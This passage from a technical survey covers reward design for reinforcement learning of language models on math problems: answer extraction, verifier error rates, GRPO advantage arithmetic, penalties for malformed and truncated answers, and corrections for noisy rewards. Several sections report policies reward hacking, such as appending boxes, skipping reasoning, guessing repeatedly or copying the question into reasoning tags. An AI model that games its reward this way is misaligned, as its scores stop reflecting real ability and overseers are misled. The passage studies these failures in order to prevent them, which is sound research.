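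Selecting problems with integer answers, instead of rewriting problems to have them, avoids both errors but discards more data. *ReDiPPO* (2026) kept only the integer-answer problems in DeepMath-103K, which were 40,188 of roughly 103,000, or about 39%. No answer-matching rule can check proofs, but this filter also excludes problems whose answers are fractions, surds, formulas, intervals or sets. A policy trained only on the remaining problems gets no direct reward for stating such answers correctly.

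### What a strict format cannot stop

A policy can still earn reward by guessing, because every rule described here accepts a single boxed number that is right, even if the policy solved nothing. This isn't a false positive, since the answer is correct. Integer answers make guessing easier when a few small values are common. If 3% of reference answers are 2, a policy that always answers 2 earns the reward 3% of the time, far less often than one that solves 40% of its problems. Whether training would favor guessing is less clear on very hard problems, where one lucky guess gets the maximum advantage if the other seven rollouts in its group of eight are wrong. However, the same guess gets a negative advantage on other problems where it is wrong and some rollouts are right.

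Extraction rules also don't affect the comparison that follows. If the verifier tolerates small numerical differences, a slightly wrong number in a single clean box passes all four rules in the table. The rules don't correct wrong reference answers, and a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning still earns full reward.

### How many correct answers the rules reject

Xin's audit gives the most detailed account of how such rules reject correct answers. It started from 4,990 reference answers, of which 2,000 were synthetic and the rest came from GSM8K (a set of grade-school word problems), MATH and a larger collection called Big-Math. One group of rewrites kept each answer's value, so every rejection was certainly a false negative, and no human or stronger model had to judge it. A second group changed the value, for instance by adding one, so every acceptance was certainly a false positive.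 The audit used 43 kinds of rewrite in 14 categories and collected 307,420 verdicts.

The audit covered two configurations of Math-Verify, one with its default search for LaTeX and one limited to plain expressions. It also covered a string normaliser derived from the one in *DeepSeekMath* and a cascade that tries an exact string match, then a numerical comparison, then a symbolic one. Xin scored each of the four only on the categories it is meant to handle, and found acceptance rates between 53.8% and 95.2%.

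Those rates do not all rest on the same rewrites. The string normaliser, for example, makes no claim to handle sets or unreduced fractions, and it rejected every one of them. Adding back the categories that Xin set aside puts all four verifiers on the same 31,266 rewrites:

| Verifier | Accepted, categories it claims to handle | Accepted, all 31,266 rewrites |
|---|---|---|
| String normaliser | 95.2% | 87.0% |
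| Three-step cascade | 87.3% | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, LaTeX (default) | 79.9% | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions | 53.8% | 41.7% |

The last column is calculated from Xin's counts. In that column, the string normaliser no longer leads, and the plain-expression setting is even further behind. The result is similar without the synthetic answers, where the string normaliser accepts 87.8% of the rewrites it is meant to handle and the cascade accepts 88.3%.

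The failures cluster in a few categories. The default Math-Verify setting rejected 37% of rewrites that changed only whitespace or punctuation, and the plain-expression setting rejected half of them. The default setting also rejected 38% of rewritten sets, and the string normaliser rejected 35% of rewritten square roots. The cascade never rejected a correct answer. Its failures were all crashes or timeouts, and it returned no verdict on any set or unreduced fraction.

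Much of this would be easy to fix. If trimming stray spaces and punctuation fixed every failure of that kind, the default Math-Verify setting would accept nearly 99% of the rewrites instead of 80%. A full stop after an answer has no mathematical meaning, so trimming it shouldn't let in any wrong answers. Handling more types of expression is a harder decision, because the added code might accept wrong answers.

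The cascade described earlier accepts off-by-one answers to large integers because it applies the same numerical tolerance to integers and decimals. That tolerance makes sense only for rounded decimals. Of the 1,287 off-by-one answers that Xin tested, the cascade accepted 206, while the other three configurations rejected them all. Its overall false-positive rate of 16% combines results from both sides of a sharp boundary at 10,000, below which it rejects off-by-one answers and above which it accepts them. Comparing integers exactly and keeping the tolerance for decimals would remove these false positives.

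The audit counts every rewrite equally, but a policy may add a full stop constantly and almost never write a set. In the collections Xin drew on, set and interval notation made up only 0.1% of answers. The percentages therefore show where the verifiers fail, but how much is lost in a particular training run depends on how often the policy writes each form.

### How far extraction alone can move a score

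*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024) is the source of a widely repeated figure, that answer extraction can change MATH scores by up to 10 points. The team found that models often ignored the answer format shown in their prompt. They replaced a single required phrase with three ways of finding the answer: the phrase, the last box, and the text between the last two dollar signs. They write that this "can sometimes improve reported scores by up to 10 points". That is a maximum, not an average, and it comes from tests of finished models, so it doesn't measure how much a policy loses in training.

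A fixed-format rule can greatly lower a model's score. When Hugging Face re-marked 3,751 models on 1,324 hard MATH problems with a new verifier, the average score rose by 4.66 points, but the DeepSeek models' scores almost tripled because they box their answers and the old verifier couldn't read boxes. The new verifier also improved parsing and comparison, so these gains didn't come from extraction alone. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* separates the effects by marking the same 4,000 responses from Qwen3-8B to MATH-500 problems in three ways. The prompt asked for an "Answer:" line, but Qwen3 had learned to box its answers, and DAPO's default verifier accepted only 18.6%. Adding a search for a box raised this by about 60 points to 78.2%, and replacing string comparison with Math-Verify's symbolic comparison raised it by another 18 to 96.4%.

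A model may follow the instruction and still be marked wrong. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (2026) found that Qwen3-4B often put a boxed answer on the "Answer:" line inside display mathematics, which LaTeX marks with double dollar signs. DAPO's verifier keeps only the text between the first two dollar signs, which in this case is empty. Allowing for such layouts raised the model's score from 6.28% to 24.34%. The researchers still compared answers exactly and did not search for them elsewhere in the response.

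### Whether the policy learns the format

Training can remove some of this loss, because a policy rewarded only for answers in one format can learn to use that format. The clearest case comes from the decimal arithmetic experiments described earlier. Both models finished within half a point of the clean run even when the verifier rejected correct answers that contained a common formatting mark.

How quickly the policy learns the required format depends on how often it already uses it. Suppose it solves 40% of its problems but uses the format only 5% of the time, independently of whether it is right. The verifier then accepts 2% of rollouts, and 15% of groups of eight contain at least one accepted response. Each of those groups reinforces the format, which every problem requires. If the policy uses the format once in a thousand responses, only 0.3% of groups contain an accepted response, or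 about one group every ten steps at 256 rollouts per step. Stating the format in the prompt, or teaching it with a few examples before the run, is an easy way to avoid this slow start.

A policy can't learn to avoid every rejection caused by formatting. It can learn to leave out full stops because that works on every problem. But if the dataset uses both factored and expanded forms, the policy can't reliably learn whether the reference answer to a new problem is written as (x − 1)² or x² − 2x + 1. A verifier that compares strings will therefore keep rejecting some correct answers however long training lasts. Symbolic comparison or an integer-only dataset is a better remedy than more training.

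Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B with GRPO, using rewards from either Math-Verify or their own model-based verifier. They report that under Math-Verify the policies began "consistently appending \boxed{}", which they call reward hacking. The notation could mean an empty box or LaTeX's box command in general. An empty box matches no reference answer, and it would displace the real answer if the verifier grades only the last box. It could be rewarded only if the verifier rewarded the mere presence of a box. If the policies were boxing real answers, they had learned the format, which is reward hacking only if it gets wrong answers rewarded.

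The final results suggest that neither verifier did much damage. Chen and colleagues had people mark the responses, so a model couldn't gain from formatting alone. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.2% after training with Math-Verify and 73.0% with the model-based verifier, while Llama3.1-8B scored 60.4% and 61.2%. Several of those benchmarks are not mathematical, which puts a mathematical parser like Math-Verify at a disadvantage.

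A model that learns the expected format can also appear to have improved at mathematics. The Qwen3-8B model from the three-way comparison went through 100 steps of training meant to shorten its responses, with no reward from any verifier. Its writing became plainer, and it more often ended with the "Answer:" line the prompt asked for. Its accuracy rose from 18.6% to 85.0% under DAPO's verifier but fell from 96.4% to 93.0% under Math-Verify. Most of that fall was an extraction error, because Math-Verify couldn't find some answers that had no box. A rise in reward under a strict verifier therefore needs checking against a second verifier that can read both the old and new formats.

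## What reward to give missing, multiple and malformed answers

When a strict extraction rule doesn't find exactly one readable final answer in a response, the designer has to decide whether that response should earn the same 0 as a wrong answer or something lower. GRPO scores each rollout against the rest of its group, so a lower reward for one kind of response changes the advantage of all the others.

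### What hedging earns

Suppose a policy has three candidate answers to a problem, with 40%, 30% and 20% chances of being correct. A correct single answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The policy can give only its best guess or list all three.

| What the verifier does with several answers | Expected reward, best guess alone | Expected reward, all three |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts any match | 0.4 | 0.9 |
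| Grades only the last one | 0.4 | 0.4 at most |
| Gives 0 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Gives −1 | 0.4 | −1 |

All but the first of these rules stop hedging from increasing reward, but they differ in how strongly training discourages hedging once a policy has learned it. Suppose that on every problem of this kind, four of the eight rollouts give only the best guess and the other four list all three candidates, with the best guess last. When a group splits evenly between two reward values, GRPO gives the higher-reward half an advantage of +1 and the lower-reward half −1.

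If the verifier accepts any matching answer, lists score higher than single answers on the half of these problems where the second or third candidate is correct. They tie on the other half, which gives the policy no training signal. If the verifier counts only the last answer, lists and single answers always tie, so training makes hedging neither more nor less common.

If responses with multiple answers get 0, single answers score higher on the 40% of problems where the best guess is correct and tie on the other 60%. If responses with multiple answers get −1, single answers score higher on every problem, including the 60% where they are wrong. The extra pressure against hedging therefore comes entirely from groups in which training reinforces a wrong answer because the response gave only one.

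### How a third reward level changes the advantages

Many recipes give wrong answers −1 instead of 0. With only two reward levels, this makes no difference under GRPO. Moving from {0, 1} to {−1, 1} doubles both the distance of every reward from the group's mean and the standard deviation, so the advantages stay the same.

A third reward level does make a difference. The table shows a group with two correct, four wrong and two malformed rollouts, where a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0.

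| Rollouts | Malformed earns 0 | Malformed earns −0.1 | Malformed earns −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 correct | +1.73 | +1.72 | +1.41 |
| 4 wrong | −0.58 | −0.50 | 0 |
| 2 malformed | −0.58 | −0.72 | −1.41 |

With a penalty of 1, the wrong answers sit exactly at the group's mean, and the update no longer discourages them. In general, if c rollouts are correct and f are malformed, and each malformed one loses m, the mean reward in a group of G is

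(c − m·f) / G

A wrong answer earns 0, so its advantage is negative only when the number of correct rollouts in the group (c) is greater than the number of malformed ones times the penalty for each (m·f). If one rollout is correct, four are wrong and three are malformed with a reward of −1 each, the wrong ones get an advantage of +0.38, and training makes them more likely.

Adding a third reward level for malformed answers most affects groups with no correct rollout. If six rollouts are wrong and two are malformed, the wrong ones get an advantage of +0.58 and the malformed ones −1.73. A penalty of 0.1 gives the same advantages as a penalty of 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the penalty's size. The policy would learn nothing from this group with two reward levels, but with three it is rewarded for format alone. On hard problems, most groups may be like this.

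Scoring a missing answer above a wrong one has the opposite fault, because training can then reinforce not answering. For example, if correct, missing and wrong answers earn 1, 0 and −1, and the eight rollouts include two correct, two missing and four wrong answers, each rollout with a missing answer gets an advantage of +0.30.

*GRPO-LEAD* (2025), a variant of GRPO for shorter mathematical reasoning, observes that under a 0/1 reward a guess is better than no answer. It gives wrong answers −1, so a response with probability p of being correct has an expected reward of about 2p − 1, which is positive only when p exceeds one half. But GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so the sign of a reward has no effect by itself, and the threshold of one half matters only if some other response earns 0. In this variant, correct answers also earn more when they are short. The −1 more plausibly helps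 by widening the gap between right and wrong answers relative to these length-based differences in reward.

### Reward values in published recipes

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes an accuracy reward plus an equally weighted format reward for putting the reasoning between a pair of tags. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models with rewards of 1 and 0, and tested a stricter version on two of them. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* (2025) also used 1 and 0. In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) trained on logic puzzles and added a format score of 1 or −1 to an answer score of 2, −1.5 or −2. *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* (2026) uses three reward levels, while *ReSPO* (2026) keeps the two from *DAPO*.

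The last column of the table shows GRPO applied to the same group of two correct, four wrong and two malformed rollouts. Xie and colleagues used a different algorithm, so their figure is only for comparison.

| Recipe | Correct | Wrong | Missing or malformed | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *DeepSeek-R1*, if each part is worth 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| *DAPO* and *ReSPO* | 1 | −1 | −1 | −0.58 |
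| Zeng and colleagues, main runs | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Zeng and colleagues, strict version | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| *Open-Reasoner-Zero* | 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Xie and colleagues | 3 | −0.5 | −3 | −0.12 |
| *Not All Tokens Learn Alike* | 1 | −1 | −2 | −0.23 |

A separate format reward can have the same effect as a penalty for malformed answers. Rewards of 2, 1 and 0 are just 1, 0 and −1 with one added to each, so GRPO computes the same advantages from both. If the format and correctness rewards have equal weights, a wrong answer inside the tags also earns as much as a correct answer without them.

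Some recipes set penalties for specific faults. *Pushing the Boundaries of Natural Reasoning* (2026) gives a harsh penalty for timeouts and repetition loops and a moderate one for responses with no extractable answer. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026) subtracts between 0 and 1 from the reward when a response breaks the required layout, for instance by marking its reasoning twice, so a correct answer in the wrong layout still earns some reward.

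Such partial credit is reasonable when the fault leaves no doubt about which answer to grade, but it handles hedging poorly. If the verifier accepts any match and subtracts a penalty for extra answers, listing the three candidates from the earlier example earns 0.9 minus the penalty. That is more than the 0.4 for a single guess whenever the penalty is below 0.5.

### Format rewards and exploration

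Zeng and colleagues tested the strict version, in which a response received −1 if it broke the required format, such as a box around the final answer. Llama-3.1-8B, which followed the format poorly at first, wrote longer and longer responses without becoming more accurate, and its training collapsed. Qwen-2.5-7B followed the format from the start, but its accuracy and reasoning length both fell later in the run. Zeng and colleagues conclude that the penalty punishes many correct attempts and so discourages exploration.

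In their comparison, the version without the penalty also rewarded correct answers that broke the format, so the comparison doesn't show what would have happened if such answers had earned 0. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* comes closer to that case. Its verifier checked only the text between answer tags and gave 0 to everything else. The base model learned to use the tags early in training without a format reward, though the prompt already led it to use them most of the time. In preliminary experiments, the team found that more complicated rewards were unnecessary and could allow reward hacking.

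There is little controlled evidence that a separate format reward helps. *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a survey of attempts to reproduce that model, found no rigorous ablation showing a benefit. *PrAg-PO* (2026) reports that simple format bonuses often gave the best results. However, one rule, meant to stop the policy from writing gibberish after it had finished, required fewer than 70 characters after the boxed answer and caused early collapse. Such a limit doesn't always cause collapse, since *ReSPO* trained with DAPO's strict mode, which also restricts trailing text.

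A policy can also collect a format reward without solving anything. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) trained a model on the same prompts with three different rewards, one run each:

| Reward | Accuracy on test problems |
|---|---|
| Model before training | 67.3% |
| Correct answers | 78.7% |
| Format only | 63.7% |
| Random | 47.7% |

With the format-only reward, 99% of responses had the required answer line, but accuracy was lower than before training. These figures come from each model's single most likely response. Average accuracy over eight sampled responses rose from 42.5% to 60.3% under the same reward, probably because more samples ended in an answer the verifier could read.

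While Xie and colleagues were refining their format rule, their policy exploited it by skipping the reasoning, guessing repeatedly, or filling the reasoning tags with a copy of the question. They then required each tag to appear exactly once and in the right order. They call the final reward "nearly unhackable", but they base this claim on their own monitoring of one kind of puzzle.

The weight of a format reward matters because a model can earn it more reliably than the reward for a correct answer. *FrameThinker* (2025) trained a model to answer questions about long videos by requesting particular frames. When the format reward was about as large as the accuracy reward, the model learned to guess immediately instead of requesting frames, because each request risked a format error. The team dropped the format reward.

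A penalty meant to discourage a shortcut can teach the policy worse behavior. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning* (2026), one reward tried to discourage copying by giving −1 if the correct answer appeared anywhere in the reasoning and +1 otherwise. The policy learned to keep the correct number out of its reasoning and then guessed. This reward and two others that failed were not tied to correct answers early in training, when the policy was still getting almost none right.

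### Groups in which every answer is wrong

By the arithmetic above, any extra term in the reward should act at full strength when a group has no correct rollout. *The Filter Metric is Safety-Critical* (Yu, 2026) tested this with a length penalty. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct was trained on GSM8K for 40 steps, and each response lost up to 0.3 in reward depending on its length. The shortest answer in an all-wrong group therefore earned the most. Across four runs, accuracy fell from about 71.5% to an average of 8.0%, and the final responses were 3 to 18 tokens long.

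The same length penalty did no visible damage when Yu set the advantage to zero in every group whose rollouts were all correct or all wrong, and those runs ended at 75.4% accuracy. Filtering on the full reward, including the length penalty, ended at 4.0% because differences in length kept nearly every all-wrong group in the batch. DAPO's recipe filters on correctness, but the verl library also lets users filter on the full reward. Changing only that setting in verl's DAPO trainer, from correctness to full reward, lowered final accuracy from 76.3% to 16.0%.

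Single runs on MATH showed the same pattern, and a seven-billion-parameter model's score fell to zero within 30 steps. On GSM8K, this larger model already solved 91% of the problems and at most one group in 32 was all wrong, leaving few groups for the penalty to affect. Designers tend to add such penalties when a task is hard for the model, which is when all-wrong groups are common.

A format penalty had a milder effect. Yu subtracted 0.3 from the reward for wrong answers that lacked the expected answer marker, and accuracy ended between 73.6% and 76.9% with or without a filter. Yu suggests that adding a marker leaves the solution intact, whereas shortening a response destroys the answer. Yu ran each setup only once, and 40 steps may be too few to show a slower decline.

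*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) studied language-model agents and found that collapse required three things together: an extra reward term, division by the standard deviation, and all-wrong groups. Removing any one of them prevented collapse, but filtering out the all-wrong groups only partly restored performance. Dropping the division worked better. When Yu also dropped the division, the collapse disappeared, and the seven-billion-parameter model reached 67.5% on MATH without any filter.

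Without the division, a penalty keeps its intended size. In the earlier group of six wrong and two malformed rollouts, a penalty of 0.1 gives the wrong rollouts an advantage of +0.025 and the malformed ones −0.075. In a group with two correct and six wrong answers, the advantages are +0.75 and −0.25, so correctness has a much larger effect than the penalty.

### Truncated responses

A response truncated at the length limit has no final answer either, but its reasoning may have been sound. Training can score it as wrong, mask it (leave it out of the update), or add a penalty for its length. The table shows a group with two correct, four wrong and two truncated responses, scored on DAPO's scale of 1 and −1. Its masking figures include the truncated responses in the group's average.

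| Treatment | Correct | Wrong | Truncated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score as wrong | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Mask | +1.73 | −0.58 | no update |
| Score as wrong and subtract 1 more | +1.61 | −0.23 | −1.15 |

Masking treats a truncated response better than a wrong one, so a policy that can't solve a problem can avoid a negative advantage by never finishing. The extra penalty removes that option but weakens the pressure against wrong answers.

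*DAPO* treats a plain score of −1 for truncated responses as a source of noise, because it punishes good reasoning for being long. Masking these responses raised the AIME 2024 score from 30 to 36. Another change brought it to 38, and a gradual length penalty then raised it to 41. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows linearly to 1 at the 20,480-token limit, so a response of 18,432 tokens loses 0.5. The changes were cumulative, so the gains may not carry over to a recipe that uses only one of them.

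The size of this penalty depends on the reward scale. A correct answer earns 2 more than a wrong one on DAPO's scale, but only 1 more on a 0/1 scale. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) therefore halves the penalty when it switches to the 0/1 scale. Copying the penalty unchanged would make length count twice as much relative to correctness.

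Other experiments give mixed results. Gupta and Joshi conclude from the literature that masking helps when the length limit is short but not when it is long. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of common training tricks, found that masking improved short and medium-length reasoning but did little for tasks that need very long reasoning. Masking made responses shorter under a limit of 8,000 tokens and longer under a limit of 20,000.

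*VL Norm* (2025) tested masking and the gradual penalty on Countdown, a game of combining numbers to reach a target, and neither helped a three-billion-parameter model. Masking produced the longest responses, probably because long responses were no longer penalized. The gradual penalty produced the shortest, which limited exploration. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that responses also grew longer when it trained on only the eight shortest of every 16. The paper says this probably happened because the policy stopped learning from long wrong answers.

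Masking some truncated responses may work better than masking all of them. *Breaking Training Bottlenecks* (2026), which concerns programming, masked only a share of the responses that reached the length limit without being incorrect or ending in a repeated passage. Training was more stable than with full masking, where performance rose quickly and then fell. Final performance was higher than with either full masking or no masking.

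Truncated responses often become rarer without special treatment. In *PAEC* (2026), about a tenth of responses hit the length limit at the start of training and earned no positive reward, but that share dropped quickly as the policy adapted. Withholding reward in this way is acceptable if the limit leaves room for a full solution. If it doesn't, scoring truncated responses as wrong teaches the policy to avoid long solutions, and raising the limit is a better fix than changing the reward.

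Truncation can also distort the evaluation of the finished policy. In *Is it RL or Data?*, between 20% and 55% of the trained models' responses to unfamiliar kinds of problems hit the 4,352-token limit, so the team could not draw any conclusions from those scores.

### When zero is enough

A reward of 0 for multiple answers is enough once the policy sometimes earns a reward with a single answer, because each such success raises its group's average reward and leaves the hedged responses below average. This conclusion comes from the arithmetic, since none of these experiments compared 0 with −1 for a policy that hedges. It could fail on very hard problems. If the best guess is right only 2% of the time, few groups contain a success, so hedging left over from earlier training would fade slowly even though it earns no reward.

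For missing and malformed answers, a reward of 0 is also a safer default than a penalty when the policy already uses the format reasonably often. A penalty makes the most difference in groups without a correct rollout, where it can teach the policy the format but no mathematics. This may be worthwhile at the start of a run with a base model that rarely gives a readable answer, though prompting for the format is less risky.

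A penalty is easier to justify for behaviour that is wasteful in itself, such as repetition that runs to the length limit. It should be small enough that wrong answers keep a clearly negative advantage, as they do with a penalty of 0.1 in the group of two correct, four wrong and two malformed rollouts. Filtering out all-wrong groups by correctness prevents the penalty from dominating the update in those groups, but it also removes the groups in which a model early in training would learn the format. If the penalty has to act in those groups, it is better to drop the division by the standard deviation, so that the penalty still has an effect but a small one.

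## What rejecting correct answers costs the training run

Strict rules close loopholes, but they also reject correct answers that don't fit them. In the dice example, training penalized one such answer as much as the wrong ones. The harm depends on the other rollouts in the group, as the table shows for five groups of eight.

| Group and verdicts | Correct, accepted | Correct, rejected | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
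| 3 correct, all 3 accepted | +1.29 | | −0.77 |
| 3 correct, 1 rejected | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| 3 correct, all 3 rejected | | 0 | 0 |
| 3 correct, all 3 rejected, 1 wrong answer accepted | | −0.38 | +2.65 if accepted, −0.38 if not |
| 8 correct, 1 rejected | +0.38 | −2.65 | |

The policy learns nothing from the third group, just as if it couldn't solve the problem at all. In the fourth, the update favours the one accepted wrong answer over three right ones. In the last row, the policy has mastered the problem, but one response in an unusual format gets the largest possible penalty, which applies to the correct reasoning as well as the format.

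### How many rejected answers were correct

*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often correct answers are rejected in Big-Math-RL-Verified, a version of the Big-Math collection with more than 250,000 problems. A seven-billion-parameter reasoning model answered each problem four times, and Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based verifier, marked the answers. It rejected about 226,000 boxed answers. Two larger language models re-marked these, and both marked 87,000 of them (38.5%) correct. The team checked 200 of the 87,000 by hand and found one mistake.

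The 38.5% is a share of rejections, so it isn't the false-negative rate. The model gave about a million answers in total. Even if all the others were correct and accepted, the verifier rejected about one correct answer in ten.

The most common cause of correct answers being rejected was ordinary language in the reference answer or the response. Formatting came next, followed by differences in notation, such as an interval written as an inequality.

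Xu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 5,000 hard problems with rewards from Prime Verifier, and had the larger models re-mark the rollouts. About 20% of all rollouts were false negatives. Early in training, Prime Verifier rejected every rollout in 50% of groups, but only 35% of groups had no correct rollout, so about three in ten of the groups it rejected entirely contained a correct answer. The gap narrowed later in the run. These figures are probably high for a typical training set, because the team chose problems on which the verifier had rejected most of the reasoning model's answers, and that favours problems whose answers it can't parse.

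### A small second verifier for rejected answers

Xu and colleagues propose TinyV, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, as a remedy. It reads the question, the reference answer and the policy's answer, and returns true or false without writing any reasoning; a version that reasoned first was too slow. The team trained it on 159,000 examples, half correct and half wrong. Some came from the rejected responses described above. For others, a larger model rewrote answers in equivalent forms. During the run, TinyV checks only the answers that Prime Verifier rejects, and it added 6% to training costs.

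| Policy | Test problems | Prime Verifier alone | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | HardVerify-Math | 58.6% | 68.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Average of three other benchmarks | 49.5% | 49.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | HardVerify-Math | 62.7% | 69.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Average of three other benchmarks | 55.3% | 56.9% |

The gains averaged 2.6 and 2.8 points across the four benchmarks. Most of that came from HardVerify-Math, a set of 250 problems that the team chose because rule-based verifiers grade their answers poorly. The gains on the other three benchmarks may be understated, because Prime Verifier graded them and would have rejected correct answers in formats it can't parse.

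Avoiding such problems also has a drawback. The team trained both models on 5,000 problems from DeepScaleR, whose answers are easy for rules to mark. The resulting policies scored 53.0% and 55.8% on HardVerify-Math, below the policies trained on Big-Math with Prime Verifier alone, although the two problem sets differ in other ways.

As Gupta and Joshi point out, Xu and colleagues don't report TinyV's false-positive rate. This omission is serious because every wrong answer TinyV accepts is one the rules had already rejected.

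### Random rejections slow learning down

If a verifier rejects correct answers at random, the equation from Rad and colleagues predicts that training will take longer but reach the same final result. As a rule of thumb, a run with a J of 0.5 needs about twice as many steps as one with a perfect verifier.

The rule is approximate because learning speed depends on J / σ, and errors also change σ, the standard deviation that GRPO divides by. The next table uses this ratio to compare learning speed with two verifiers that both have a J of 0.8, as a percentage of the speed with a perfect verifier.

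| Share of rollouts that are correct | Verifier rejects 20% of correct answers | Verifier accepts 20% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 89% | 41% |
| 50% | 82% | 82% |
| 95% | 41% | 89% |

False positives do more damage when the policy is weak because it writes more wrong answers for the verifier to accept. At 5% accuracy, a verifier with false-positive and false-negative rates of 20% wrongly accepts 19 of every 100 responses and wrongly rejects only one.

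False negatives do most of their damage late in training. If the verifier never rejects a correct answer, σ shrinks as the policy approaches perfect accuracy, which magnifies the advantage of fixing the last mistakes. The remaining error then falls in inverse proportion to the square of the number of steps. If the verifier rejects even a small constant share of correct answers, σ stops shrinking, and the error eventually falls only in inverse proportion to the number of steps.

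The equation predicts that false positives do more harm than false negatives when the model is wrong most of the time, and an experiment by Rad and colleagues fits this prediction. Gupta and Joshi report that the programming model in that experiment, which was wrong most of the time, scored 20.8 after clean training. At a J of 0.3, it scored 16.0 when most of the errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives.

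Both runs also finished below the clean one, although the equation predicts that they will all reach the same level. A run that learns more slowly can finish lower if training stops after a fixed number of steps. A KL penalty, a common addition to the training objective that keeps the policy close to its starting point, can also lower the final result. Gupta and Joshi note that with this penalty, the level at which learning settles depends on J, so longer training may not close the gap.

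### Training with flipped rewards

Lv and colleagues, whose results Gupta and Joshi report, tested much heavier noise. On a share of the questions, they rewarded wrong answers instead of correct ones. They trained with PPO, an older relative of GRPO. When they flipped the rewards on 40% of questions, the average J was only 0.2, but Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.82% to 72.02% on MATH-500, compared with 75.85% after clean training. At 50% flips, J is zero and the model learned nothing, as the equation predicts.

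Llama-3.1-8B did much worse. Its training collapsed when 30% of questions had flipped rewards, even though J was still 0.4, a value at which the equation predicts only slower learning. A tolerance measured on one model therefore may not hold for another.

Qwen models may also look more tolerant of wrong rewards than they are. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. One explanation is that the model had already seen many of these problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) trained it on arithmetic problems it could not have seen. Random or incorrect rewards then gave small, unstable gains at best, and inverted rewards quickly ruined its performance. Lv and colleagues used the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B, so this explanation may not fully apply to their result.

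### Correcting the update for known error rates

If a designer knows how often the verifier errs, a formula can cancel the errors on average. Cai and colleagues developed two. The backward correction replaces each reward r with an estimate of the reward a perfect verifier would have given:

r̂ = (r − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR)

Suppose the false-positive rate is 10% and the false-negative rate is 20%, so J is 1 − 0.1 − 0.2 = 0.7. An accepted response now gets a reward of 0.9 / 0.7 = 1.29, and a rejected one gets −0.1 / 0.7 = −0.14. The verifier accepts 80% of correct responses and 10% of wrong ones, so the average reward is 1 for correct responses and 0 for wrong ones, the same as with a perfect verifier.

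This correction needs both error rates, and dividing by J magnifies the noise when J is small. The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate. It gives each response a weight that takes the place of its advantage:

w = r − (1 − FNR)

In the same example, an accepted response gets +0.2 and a rejected one gets −0.8. Correct responses average 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, and wrong ones average 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7. On average, training neither reinforces nor discourages correct responses and makes wrong ones less likely, which raises the share of correct ones.

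Neither correction works as a direct replacement for the GRPO reward. Both only shift or stretch the original values of 0 and 1, which leaves GRPO's advantages unchanged. Cai and colleagues therefore bypass the usual normalisation. Their comparisons with ordinary GRPO change both the reward and the normalisation, so some of the benefit could come from no longer dividing by the standard deviation. Dropping that division prevented collapse in the length-penalty experiments described earlier.

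### Estimating the false-negative rate during the run

Cai and colleagues estimate the false-negative rate by sending a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV. According to Gupta and Joshi, the sample is about 10% of the rejected answers. Suppose the rules accept 96 of 256 rollouts and reject 160. TinyV rechecks 16 of the rejected answers and finds two correct, which suggests about 20 of the 160 are correct. If all the accepted answers are correct, the false-negative rate is 20 / (96 + 20), or 17%. If TinyV had found only one, the estimate would have been 9%. The method averages over recent steps because the estimate from a single step is so rough.

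The forward correction works almost as well when the estimated rate is somewhat off. With a true rate of 20%, its results barely changed for estimates between 10% and 30%. The backward correction did worse when the estimates were too high.

Cai and colleagues compared several sources of reward on four small models. The figures are average accuracy over six benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | Rules | TinyV alone | Rules, TinyV rechecks some rejections | Rules with forward correction |
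|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 20.3% | 31.6% | 27.0% | 30.1% | 33.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 45.2% | 50.8% | 49.6% | 51.2% | 53.2% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 12.6% | 15.9% | 8.7% | 14.1% | 17.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 25.2% | 41.1% | 29.6% | 39.3% | 43.1% |

The forward correction beat the plain rules by 1.4 to 2.4 points. Rechecking rejections without the correction made three of the four models worse than the rules alone, which seems to conflict with the gains Xu and colleagues found. The training problems may explain the difference, because they came from DeepScaleR, where rules rarely misread an answer. TinyV therefore had few correct answers to recover, and its own false positives would have mattered more. But if false negatives were rare, the forward correction also had little to correct, and its gain may come more from the change in normalisation.

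Another test added errors to the rewards used to train Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B. The verifier accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected either 5% or 45% of correct ones, depending on their format. Without correction, average accuracy fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though J was positive for both formats. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. Every run that dropped the normalisation also added a correction, so the test can't separate the two effects.

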